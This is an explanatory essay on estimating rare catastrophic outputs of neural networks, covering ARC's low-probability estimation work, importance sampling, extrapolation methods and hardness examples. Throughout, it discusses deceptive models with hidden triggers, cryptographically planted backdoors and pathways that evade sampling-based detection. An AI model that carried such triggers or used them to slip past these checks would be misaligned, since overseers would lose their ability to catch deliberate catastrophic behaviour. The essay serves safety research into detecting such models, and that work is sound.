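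That is a much weaker requirement, but the estimator still faces a search problem, because the whole excess may depend on one link, as in the 2032 example. ARC hopes that whenever a model deliberately decides to act catastrophically, an estimator could detect this from some available information. It reasons that because training selected the model, a parallel process of similar efficiency might be able to track what training put into it. This is a research aim that ARC has not yet achieved.

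The comparison also needs the benign model's probability to be very low. Wu and Hilton say that the definition of catastrophe must be strict enough that a model could not meet it "by accident". An imperfect catastrophe detector can raise the measured probability. If it wrongly flags a harmless action on one input in 10^7, both models have a measured probability of about 10^-7, and the deceptive model's extra 10^-9 raises its figure by only 1%. The estimator would then need to be accurate to better than 1%, rather than just to the right order of magnitude. ARC accepts that if false alarms are more common than the deceptive model's mistakes, the two kinds of model cannot be told apart.

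Missing some catastrophes matters less. A detector that recognises only one real catastrophe in 1,000 lowers the deceptive model's figure from 10^-9 to 10^-12, which is still far above the benign model's. But as ARC also points out, a model that can identify catastrophic actions the detector can never recognise could take only those actions and look benign.

The excess must also appear on the distribution D. Wu and Hilton suggest making D "wide enough" to give some probability to any input the model might meet in deployment, but that probability may be too small to help. ARC mentions a deceptive model that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. If the solution is one particular string of 256 bits and D supplies random bits, the chance of drawing it is about 10^-77, so far below the benign model's 10^-40 that even an exact estimate would show no excess.

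### Safety cases and training

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. It requires an upper bound on the tail probability, so detecting an excess is not sufficient, and the sum over the modelled pathways is only a lower bound. Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance of any catastrophe in a billion uses, which means a tail probability of at most about 10^-11. For the spread network, the estimator that modelled ten pathways returns exactly 10^-11, so the system passes. The true probability is 10^-8, so the developer should expect about ten catastrophes in those billion uses. Comparing the same estimate with a benign model's 10^-40 would have flagged the network.

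One response is to prefer methods that tend to overestimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* compares its new estimator with Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), Wu and Hilton's method of recombining parts of ordinary activations as if they were independent. QLD usually overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens, and it did better than the new estimator when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. The paper suggests that such a method may be preferable for conservative audits of catastrophic risk.

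A tendency to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound. QLD uses activations from sampled inputs, so its estimate leaves out any dedicated pathway that never ran on those inputs, and overestimating the contribution of the ordinary pathways may not make up for this. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* likewise describes its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds on harmful behaviour.

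The omitted share also matters when developers train a network to lower the estimate. If training removes the pathways that the estimator has modelled and changes nothing else, the estimate falls to zero in both networks, but the actual risk falls by 90% in the concentrated network and by only 0.1% in the spread one.

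## Can rare outputs be estimated without looking at mechanisms?

According to step 3 of the objection, an estimator must model every part of the network, but several estimation methods model no mechanisms. Some search for inputs that produce the rare output, and others extrapolate from less extreme behaviour. If these methods estimate tail probabilities well, the objection fails as a general claim about rare outputs.

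### Wu and Hilton's experiment

Wu and Hilton compared both approaches on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. They used eight distributions of random text in which each token is independent of the others, so the texts make no sense. One distribution consists of English words and punctuation, and another puts "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" before a string of capital letters and punctuation marks. They developed their methods on four of the distributions and got similar results when they tried the finished methods on the other four.

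They estimated the true probabilities by running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution and counting how often each token got the highest score. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, or used all such tokens where there were fewer. A token at the bottom of this range got the highest score only about four times, so its measured probability is uncertain by about half.

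Each method had a budget of roughly 2^16 (65,536) runs per target token. With that budget, plain sampling would find a token of probability 10^-5 about half the time, and one of probability 10^-9 almost never. Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's raw estimates x with a fitted formula, ax^c + b. Plain sampling nearly always returns zero, so after this adjustment it gives nearly every token the same estimate.

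### Two ways to search

Importance sampling draws inputs from a proposal, a distribution Q that favours the rare event, and then corrects for the change. It relies on the identity

p = E[C(M(x)) × D(x)/Q(x)], where x ~ Q.

Here E means the average over draws from Q, and D(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of the input x under the two distributions. Suppose half of the draws from Q produce the event, and each of those inputs is 10^-8 times as likely under D as under Q. The estimate is then 0.5 × 10^-8 = 5 × 10^-9, and calculating it doesn't require knowing why those inputs produce the event.

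The difficulty is finding a good proposal. Wu and Hilton's first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), adjusts each position in the input separately:

1. Draw 256 inputs from the current proposal, which is D in the first round, and compute an estimate from them.
2. For each position and each possible token, use the gradient (the slope of the target token's score) to approximate how much that token would raise the score if it stood there. Average the result over the 256 inputs to get s_i(x_i), the value of putting token x_i at position i.
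3. Change the proposal at each position to Q_i(x_i) ∝ D_i(x_i) × exp(s_i(x_i)/T), so that helpful tokens become more likely. The constant T controls how strongly.
4. Repeat for 256 rounds, smoothing the values of s_i across rounds, and average all the estimates.

ITGIS treats the positions in the text independently, so it can learn that a certain word near the end raises the target token's score, but not that the score rises only when the last two words match.

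Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) removes this restriction by scoring the whole input. Its proposal is Q(x) ∝ D(x) × exp(S(x)/T), where S(x) is the target token's score on x. There are too many inputs to list, so MHIS takes a random walk through them. At each step it picks a random position and proposes a new token there, using the gradient to favour tokens likely to raise S(x). It then accepts or rejects the change using a rule that makes the walk visit each input in proportion to Q(x) in the long run. MHIS discards the early part of the walk and computes its estimate from 65,536 later inputs.

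Wu and Hilton adapted the substitution step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. They point out that any method of searching for bad behaviour can become an importance sampling method if the ratios D(x)/Q(x) are computable.

### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) never needs an input that produces the target token. It works as follows:

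1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs from D and record the final-layer activations, rescaled so that different directions are uncorrelated and vary equally.
2. Find the smallest rescaled activation that would give the target token the highest score, and note its direction.
3. Split every recorded activation into a part along that direction, a, and a remainder, b.
4. Combine every a with every b, which gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target token.

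Sorting the values of *a* avoids checking the combinations one by one, so the calculation takes little more compute than the original 65,536 runs.

The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the output. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with independent, normally distributed a and b. For an output with probability 10^-8, their formulas imply that QLD needs about 10^4 inputs if a and b matter equally and about 28,000 if b matters twice as much. If only a matters, it needs about 10^8, which is no better than plain sampling.

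QLD also assumes that a and b are independent, but the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more inputs, its results improved but levelled off before matching importance sampling. They attribute this limit to the independence assumption.

### Results

The average losses over the eight distributions were as follows (lower is better):

| Model | Same answer for every token | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
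|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models, and QLD did better than plain sampling. At least one importance sampling method beat QLD in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. The exception was Spanish text in the one-layer model. MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models grew. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens.

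A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high. Wu and Hilton also report squared errors on a logarithmic scale. For the four-layer model, these mean that estimates were typically off by a factor of 5 for MHIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for the constant answer. MHIS therefore usually got the order of magnitude roughly right. The constant answer was not much worse, because all the target tokens had probabilities in a known range only four orders of magnitude wide.

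Importance sampling compares less favourably when estimating many outputs. ITGIS and MHIS need a new search for every target token, so 256 tokens require at least 17 million runs, while QLD reuses the same 65,536 runs for all of them.

None of these methods identified what any part of the network does, so the results are evidence against the objection. But these models had no planted triggers, and ordinary mechanisms probably produced many of the target tokens, so the experiment doesn't test whether the same methods can find a dedicated pathway.

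### What ARC made of the result

QLD uses the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as independent until a reason for dependence is found. ARC had a stake in QLD because it hopes to build much better estimators on the same principle. Matolcsi, who contributed to the theory behind the experiments, writes in *Low Probability Estimation* that he is glad Wu ran them, but that they present "a negative result for our methods".

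ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports that importance sampling performed best. It adds that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, but that ARC didn't try them because it was more interested in extrapolation. Wu's *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that importance sampling performed best.

ARC gives two reasons for continuing to work on extrapolation. First, extrapolation can give a positive estimate without finding an input that produces the event, whereas importance sampling returns zero if it never finds one. Second, extrapolation may be more useful in training. Lowering an importance sampling estimate means training the network on the bad inputs that the search has found, which is ordinary adversarial training. Lowering an extrapolated estimate might also prevent failures for which nobody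 has found an example.

Hilton adds, in his talk *Low Probability Estimation*, that QLD uses only the final layer, while the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of earlier layers. He said in 2025 that black-box methods, which search without analysing the network's internals, were "kind of in the lead", but that he expected methods that do analyse them to win eventually. ARC made outperforming random sampling its explicit goal that year and has since turned to simpler networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports outperforming random sampling at estimating the average output of wide networks with random parameters.

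Matolcsi's reading is fair. QLD was ARC's best attempt at the time, and it performed worse than a baseline. This result is weak evidence about methods that use more of the network's structure, but Hilton acknowledged that ARC had not shown such methods winning on realistic transformers.

### Harmful replies from larger models

In Wu and Hilton's experiment, only the input is random. Chatbots usually choose their words at random too, so a model may refuse the same request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models, repeating every request 10,000 times per model. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens at random, it gave at least one harmful reply in 10,000 tries to 74% of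 the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Their estimator applies importance sampling to the replies. It creates an unsafe version of the model by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model writes. The vector is generally the difference between the average activations on safe and unsafe examples. It then samples replies from the steered model and weights each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model.

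Strong steering produces more harmful replies, but these may differ from the harmful replies the original model would give, which makes the weights vary widely. The researchers therefore keep the proposal close to the original model, either by mixing the two models' next-token probabilities or by letting the steered model write only the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then apply them to all the requests.

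With 1,000 steered replies per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for invented facts. Its advantage was larger for rarer behaviours.

However, the comparison left out every request for which none of the 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful. It therefore tests the method mainly on probabilities of about 10^-4 and above, and omits the cases where steering would have had to find harmful replies that plain sampling missed. The researchers' estimate of 5 × 10^-12 for one request to Phi-4 is far too small for 10,000 replies to confirm.

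### Forecasting from the largest values

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that a random reply to it shows a specified behaviour. Most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they extrapolate from a small set of requests to try to predict the highest elicitation probability when the model receives many more.

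They measure the elicitation probability P of each test request and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores approximately follow

ln(share of requests scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line.

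Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log P by the same factor. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 10^-12 and the top 0.1% above 10^-9. The factor is then 3/4, because −log P falls from 12 to 9. The forecast for the highest elicitation probability is 10^-6.75 among 10,000 requests and 10^-3.8, or about 1.6 × 10^-4, among a million.

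The main test used requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

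The method underestimated the highest value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one smooth curve to all the scores. This is a small-scale example of the problem with extrapolation, since typical requests were a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because measuring how often a model gives any harmful reply takes many samples. The steering method needs fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues used it on 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests. The results from 30% of the rewordings reliably predicted the chance that the worst of the others would exceed various levels of risk.

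### Searching in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* ignores mechanisms even more fully, using only the target model's prompts and replies. Its method starts with random prompts and sets a severity threshold that keeps only the most severe fraction. It then makes random variations of those prompts, accepts only variants that are still above the threshold, raises the threshold and repeats. The estimated tail probability is the product of the shares that pass each stage. If one tenth of the prompts pass each of four thresholds and 30% of the last group reach the target severity, the estimate is 0.1^4 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^-5.

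The method can produce an estimate from as few as 200 evaluations. The researchers also applied it to two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured the probability of very long replies and, on the open models, repetitive ones. The prompts came from an artificial distribution built with a second language model, and the results changed substantially when that distribution changed. The researchers therefore say the probabilities do not estimate how often these behaviours occur in real use.

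*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a related method, which follows many partial runs at once, copies those that seem closer to the event, and divides each run's statistical weight among its copies. It measures closeness using the model's activations, so it uses internal information without explaining it. In one comparison, eight versions of the method measured closeness at the final token in layers 1 to 4. Their estimates ranged from 5.0 × 10^-5 to 1.24 × 10^-4, which agree to within a factor of three, but in seven of the eight the reported spread was larger than the estimate.

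### A missed pathway

These methods estimated some tail probabilities to within about a factor of ten without modelling the mechanisms behind them, so the objection does not hold for every rare output. The methods can still fail when a dedicated pathway produces the output, and the failure can be hard to notice.

Suppose a network has a tail probability of 10^-8, half from pathway A and half from pathway B. The search has found inputs that trigger A, so half of the draws from the proposal Q trigger it, each with a weight D(x)/Q(x) of 10^-8. The search has found no inputs that trigger B, and such inputs come up only once in a billion draws from Q.

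In 10,000 draws, about 5,000 trigger A and almost certainly none trigger B. The estimate is 0.5 × 10^-8 = 5 × 10^-9, half the true value. Every weight is either 0 or 10^-8, so the standard error calculated from the sample is 5 × 10^-11. The estimate looks accurate to within about 1%, although the true value is 100 standard errors away.

The method is still unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average. An input that triggers B has a probability of 5 × 10^-9 under D and 10^-9 under Q, so its weight is 5. A sample of 10,000 draws has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such an input. If it does, the estimate jumps to 5/10,000, which is 50,000 times too high. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates. The true standard error is about 1.6 × 10^-6, some 30,000 times the one calculated from the sample.

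*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) warns that importance sampling can produce many examples of an event with moderate weights, and therefore a low estimated variance, while significantly underestimating the event's probability. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove a more general result about stopping once the estimated variance falls below a chosen tolerance. This will probably happen by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is.

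If A contributed only 10^-12 and B contributed nearly all of the 10^-8, the estimate would be 10,000 times too low but could look just as precise. Hilton also warns against proposals that concentrate on a tiny subset of the inputs that produce the event.

Drawing half of the inputs from D itself keeps every weight at or below 2. This prevents the huge overestimates, but it doesn't help find inputs that trigger B. If 5,000 draws from D never trigger B, we can conclude only that B's probability is probably below about 6 × 10^-4, as with plain sampling.

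Mixing the steered model with the original has a similar limitation. It keeps every reply the original model could give possible, as importance sampling requires. But if the two models have equal weight at each token, a 20-token reply is only guaranteed to keep about one millionth of its original probability. Mixing therefore makes the estimate correct with unlimited samples, but may not make it more accurate with 1,000.

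A search can find pathway B much more easily if inputs that nearly trigger it score higher than ordinary ones. Suppose the trigger is a string of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If each correct token raises the target score a little, a search can find them one at a time in at most 250,000 trials, and gradients may make it much faster. If the score doesn't change until all five are in place, the search has about 3 × 10^23 strings to try and nothing to guide it. Cryptography can also be used to build triggers that no feasible search can find.

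### When the far tail has another cause

Extrapolation avoids the search but assumes that the most extreme cases have the same causes as the less extreme ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that the test requests and later requests come from the same distribution.

The forecast of 1.6 × 10^-4 for the worst of a million requests can fail even if that second assumption holds. Suppose the network has a branch that one request in 100,000 triggers and that always produces the harmful reply. There is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 test requests triggers the branch. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary mechanisms, and they may lie perfectly on a straight line. But about ten of the million requests will trigger the branch, and their elicitation probability is 1.

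If the branch has no effect on other requests, a network without it would give the same 1,000 measurements. No formula applied to those measurements can distinguish the two networks, however well it fits. Step 3 is therefore correct that some dedicated pathways can't be detected from sampled behaviour alone. An estimator can detect this one only if it has a request that triggers it or some information about the network's internals, though that information may be much less than a model of every part.

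## What can an estimator leave unknown about a mechanism?

Step 3 of the objection requires an estimator to model every part of a network, but doesn't specify the level of detail. Working out how often a mechanism runs can take less knowledge than working out what it computes. ARC's researchers have described several small artificial functions that show this difference, and a general rule for filling in whatever information an estimator lacks.

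### A default for missing information

The rule is the presumption of independence, which QLD also uses. For two quantities X and Y with no known connection, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose the default estimate

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

If someone later finds a connection, the estimator revises its answer.

Mathematicians already reason this way about prime numbers. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so assuming independence by default gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that x and x + 2 are both prime. Accounting for known connections, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is odd, raises this estimate by about 30%, and the corrected estimate appears to match counts of actual primes.

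The default estimate of the probability that x and x + 1 are both prime is also 1/(ln N)². But one of two consecutive numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues point out that these estimates allow for chance but not for a connection that nobody has noticed. An estimator could return a tail probability of 10^-12 when the true figure is 10^-6, with no sign of the error.

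Extra knowledge can also make an estimate worse. Suppose that A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and that nothing else is known about them. The default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the actual sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

Nobody has yet turned the presumption of independence into a general algorithm. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have but knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Wu wrote in 2025 that there was still no satisfactory list of requirements, let alone an estimator that met them.

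### One bit used twice

ARC describes a two-layer network. The first layer receives an input x and passes on x and a bit, h(x). The function h is complicated, looks random and equals 1 on half of all inputs. The second layer computes h(x) again, compares it with the bit it received, and outputs 1 if they match. They always match, so the true probability that the network outputs 1 is 1.

Layer-by-layer modelling gives an estimate of 0.5. This method summarises the distribution of activations at one layer, then uses the summary to predict the distribution at the next. h is so complicated that the summary of the first layer doesn't capture how the bit depends on x, so the method treats the bit as a coin flip. When the second layer computes h(x) again, the method treats the result as a second, independent coin flip, which would match the first half the time.

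The error can be much larger for rare outputs. If an output required 30 such comparisons to succeed, each with a different function, the estimate would be 2^-30, or about 10^-9, even though the output occurs on every input. If the output instead required a single comparison to fail, the estimate would be 0.5, even though the output never occurs.

To get the right answer, the estimator must also use the fact that both layers apply the same function to the same input. It can then treat h(x) as one coin flip. The two bits match whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the estimate is 1. The estimator doesn't need the rule behind h or, in this example, even the probability that h equals 1.

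ARC gives an even smaller example, the circuit (x1 and x2) and (x2 and x3), whose inputs are random bits. The circuit outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8. Treating the two brackets as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which is too low because both brackets contain x2. Here too, the estimator has to account for where the circuit reuses a value, but not for what the value means.

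Christiano and colleagues built an estimator for circuits. It takes advice about which correlations to track and presumes independence elsewhere, but its probability estimates are often below 0 or above 1.

It may also be hard to find where a trained network reuses a value. In ARC's example, both layers use a function labelled h. A trained network might compute the same function in two places with different parameters, and checking that two circuits agree on every input is hard in general. So the estimator can work without a description of what h computes, but it may still have to search both layers to find the repetition.

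### Ten bits out of a hundred

Another of ARC's examples is a function that takes 100 random bits and outputs 0 or 1. Only the first ten bits affect the output, and there is no pattern in how they do so. About 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten bits give a 1.

In ARC's scheme, the explanation given to the estimator is that only the first ten bits matter. It doesn't include the 49%, because there is no structural reason for that figure. The estimator finds it by running the function on all 1,024 settings of those bits. This gives the exact answer, whereas random sampling would need about 10,000 runs just to distinguish 49% from 50%.

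If the estimator has time for only 512 runs, it can check half of the settings and count each of the others as 0.5. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. It doesn't assume that the unchecked settings resemble the checked ones, because nothing in the explanation suggests that they do.

On its own, this approach doesn't help with rare outputs. If a function of ten random bits ever outputs 1, it does so with probability at least 1/1,024. For a probability of about 10^-9, the function must depend on at least 30 bits, which have about a billion settings. Checking them all would take about as much computation as finding the event by sampling.

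The estimator can do much better if the function splits into parts. Suppose a rare output requires three patternless functions to all output 1. Each function reads its own ten bits and outputs 1 on only one of its 1,024 settings. The estimator can run each function on all its settings, which takes 3,072 runs in total, and multiply the three probabilities to get (1/1,024)³, or about 9 × 10^-10. The product is exact because the functions share no input bits. The calculation still doesn't explain why any setting gives a 1.

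ARC describes a similar reduction in sampling for a catastrophe detector that flags an output only if three independent conditions hold. If each condition holds on one input in a million, about three million runs are enough to estimate a probability of 10^-18. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18 runs. In both cases, the estimate requires knowing how the parts fit together and that they are independent, but not how each part works internally.

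### A random logic formula

ARC's third example is the 3-CNF formula, a list of clauses about variables that can be true or false. Each clause joins three terms with "or", and each term is a variable or its negation, as in "x1 or not x3 or x4". An assignment, which gives every variable a value, satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. If a network misbehaves exactly when its input satisfies a formula, its tail probability on random inputs is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula.

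A clause with three different variables is false for only one of the eight combinations of their values, so a random assignment makes it true with probability 7/8. If we treat the clauses as independent, the probability that all C of them are true is

(7/8)^C.

ARC illustrates 3-CNF formulas with one that has five variables and three clauses. Of the 32 possible assignments, 20 satisfy it, a share of 0.625, while treating the clauses as independent gives (7/8)³, or about 0.67. This estimate is slightly too high because no assignment makes two of these clauses false at once, so more assignments fail than would if the clauses were independent.

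For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the estimate is about 6 × 10^-24. With 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) assignments, we should expect about 8 million solutions. A billion random assignments would almost certainly include no solutions, but the estimate takes one line of arithmetic and uses only the number of clauses.

This estimate is exactly right on average over random formulas. The three variables in a random clause can be negated in eight ways, only one of which makes the clause false for a given assignment. The assignment therefore satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. Since the clauses are drawn independently, it satisfies all C of them with probability (7/8)^C. This holds for every assignment, so the average share of assignments that satisfy the whole formula is also (7/8)^C.

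An individual formula can differ a lot from the average. With 600 clauses, the expected number of solutions is about 2 × 10^-5. At most one such formula in 50,000 can have a solution, since the average would otherwise be higher. For nearly every formula the true share is therefore exactly zero, while the estimate is 1.6 × 10^-35. Wu mentions a conjecture that, for most random formulas with this many clauses per variable, no efficient algorithm can confirm that there is no solution.

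If someone chose the formula deliberately, the estimate can be wrong by a huge factor. For example, if all 400 clauses contain x1, every assignment in which x1 is true satisfies the formula. At least half of all assignments then satisfy it, while the estimate is 6 × 10^-24. The argument about averages fails because the signs of the terms are no longer random.

An estimator can correct for some of these choices without solving the formula. ARC's second method treats the clauses as independent given the number of true variables. Suppose that a formula has 400 clauses with randomly chosen variables and no negations. Assignments with many true variables are then much more likely to satisfy every clause. By accounting for one fact about the formula, that it has no negations, the second method gives an estimate of about 8 × 10^-9, which is 15 orders of magnitude above the first estimate and exactly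 right on average for formulas of this kind.

Accounting for a single lopsided variable also changes the estimate, raising it about sevenfold if the variable appears in 20 clauses and is never negated. ARC says that this correction is easy to make for any one variable, but that combining the corrections for all of them is not. It suggests linear regression and refers to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) for the details. Regression has a lower average squared error over random formulas than the second method, but it too can return values outside the range 0 to 1.

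### A function that may never output 1

In ARC's last example, it is unknown whether the mechanism exists. Someone draws a function at random from a collection. Half of the functions output 0 on all N possible inputs, and the other half output 1 on a single input. It is computationally hard to tell which kind a given function is.

The true probability of a 1 is either 0 or 1/N, and ARC considers 1/(2N) a reasonable estimate, which is 5 × 10^-13 if N is a trillion. The estimate is half the true probability if the special input exists and too high if it doesn't, but over many functions from the same collection, it correctly predicts the total number of 1s.

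This example bears on step 3. The estimator has included the dedicated pathway's expected contribution in its estimate without ruling the pathway out.

But the estimate depends on knowing that half of the functions have a special input. If only one function in a million had one, the right estimate would be 10^-6/N. Nobody knows what share of trained networks contain a hidden trigger, so an estimator has no comparable figure to start from. The estimate is also the same for both kinds of function, so it can't show which of two networks is safer.

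ARC uses the example to argue that, to return 1/(2N), an estimator has to allow for combinations of activations that no input could produce. Suppose an estimator instead describes a distribution of possible inputs and calculates the exact probability of a 1 on that distribution. It can get a positive answer only if the distribution includes the special input, and by assumption it is hard to tell whether such an input exists.

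The h(x) network shows why this is risky. An estimator that allows h(x) to take different values in the two layers will predict that the comparison sometimes fails, when in fact it never can. ARC tentatively proposes using summary figures, such as averages and correlations, that may not correspond to any possible distribution. ARC does not yet have a method that handles both examples.

### Complete knowledge of the wiring

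In the cases so far, the estimator has needed less than a full understanding of the function. In other cases even a full understanding isn't enough, partly because accurate estimation is NP-hard in general, as ARC acknowledges. You can see why by building a 3-CNF formula into a small network.

Give each of the 400 clauses one neuron, which outputs

max(0, 1 − t),

where t is the number of true terms in the clause. The neuron outputs 1 if all three terms are false and 0 otherwise. A final neuron outputs max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause neurons' outputs. It outputs 1 exactly when no clause is false. This network has 401 neurons, and anyone who reads its parameters can say what each of them does.

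Suppose an efficient estimator could always get this network's tail probability right to within a factor of ten. It would have to return zero when the formula has no solution and a positive number when it has one, so it would decide whether any 3-CNF formula has a solution, a problem known as 3-SAT. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method for 3-SAT exists and that counting the solutions, even approximately, is at least as hard.

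Someone could therefore fully reverse engineer this network and still not know whether its tail probability is zero. Even when counting is feasible, knowing the rules doesn't make a quick estimate reliable. Wu illustrates this with completed sudoku grids, which must satisfy 27 constraints (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes). There are about 7 × 10^21 valid grids, but treating the constraints as independent gives an estimate of 3 × 10^-5. If we first fill in every box correctly and then treat the rows and columns as independent, the estimate is still only about 15,000.

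Because of the hardness result, ARC doesn't aim for accuracy on every possible network. The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that estimation is that hard for trained networks.

### Using what training used

ARC's weaker target is an estimate that uses all the information the training process used. Suppose again that a network misbehaves when its input satisfies a formula. If the formula arose at random, (7/8)^C is a reasonable estimate, and the process that produced the formula had no better information. If training selected the formula because it has many solutions, the same estimate would be terrible, but an algorithm that followed the training could account for this because the selection happened there.

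For example, suppose an author plants a solution in a formula by picking a secret assignment to 100 variables, then drawing random clauses and keeping only those the assignment satisfies, until there are 600. A reader who treats the finished formula as random estimates the share of assignments that are solutions at 1.6 × 10^-35. The true share is at least 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31, which is about 50,000 times higher. Someone who knew the formula was built this way could correct the estimate without searching for the secret assignment.

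ARC proposes to do the same for networks by running a second algorithm alongside training. The parameters start out random, so there is nothing to explain at first. Each training step then adds a little structure, and the second algorithm updates the explanation to match. ARC allows this algorithm about as much computing time as the training itself, so the total computing time would roughly double. This version of the proposal is part of ARC's matching sampling principle.

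The estimator might have to accept parts of the explanation without checking them. ARC imagines a training algorithm that tries many random settings of the parameters and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The second algorithm can record that this happened, but it can't produce a short justification that the estimator could check.

Wu explains why access to training may be essential. Cryptographers can scramble a program so that no efficient procedure can recover how it was built, and related techniques can hide backdoors in some classifiers. An algorithm that sees only the finished network could not find such a backdoor, but one that sees every step of training might observe the secret key being created. Wu also suggests that ordinary training may be unable to plant a whole backdoor in a single step, because it follows only immediate improvements. He presents all this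 as a hope, and any use of such explanations against the worst alignment failures depends on it.

The weaker target would let an estimator leave some mechanisms almost entirely unexamined. Wu describes a hard-to-analyse part of a network, which outputs 1 with some small probability p. If training never meaningfully changed this part, the network probably can't have a strategy that relies on the exact value of p. A rough guess based on untrained networks would then be good enough. The guess could be far from the true p, and the part could still cause an accident, but Wu expects such accidents to do less damage than deliberate harm.

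The target is more demanding for what training did change. The second algorithm has to keep up with every update that adds structure, including structure unrelated to the rare output. In this form, ARC's proposal lets the estimator leave the random parts of a network unanalysed, but it may still require the estimator to model everything the network has learned.

### What the model "knows"

Matolcsi objects that the weaker target has no clear meaning. ARC's researchers sometimes say that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model or the training algorithm "knows". In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi writes that he tried hard to understand this idea during his time at ARC and still can't explain it. He returns to the chatbot that gets ten random words and ends its reply with "I want to kill you", and asks what it would mean for a training algorithm to know the probability of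 that ending.

Matolcsi considers two interpretations. In the first, the model's knowledge consists of probabilities that are implicit in its parameters because they helped it perform well, rather than by chance. He can't make sense of this version. In the second, a scheming model explicitly estimates how likely it is to see the signal it is waiting for, and we want to extract that estimate. He finds this clear, but says it is the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal its beliefs even if it would otherwise hide them. He argues that tracking distributions of activations through the network would not help, because the estimate appears in the one run in which the model makes its plan.

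This distinction can greatly change an estimate. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Under the presumption of independence, the probability of all three together is (2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10^-12. If the three properties always occur together, the true probability is 2 × 10^-4, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation comes from what people write and may not be reflected in the network's parameters.

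According to Matolcsi, ARC holds that an estimator should detect the correlation if the model represents it, and can otherwise miss it. He calls this reasonable, but he expects that models usually don't represent how often an odd prompt will make them misbehave, so an estimate held to this standard would provide little information about accidental failures in real use.

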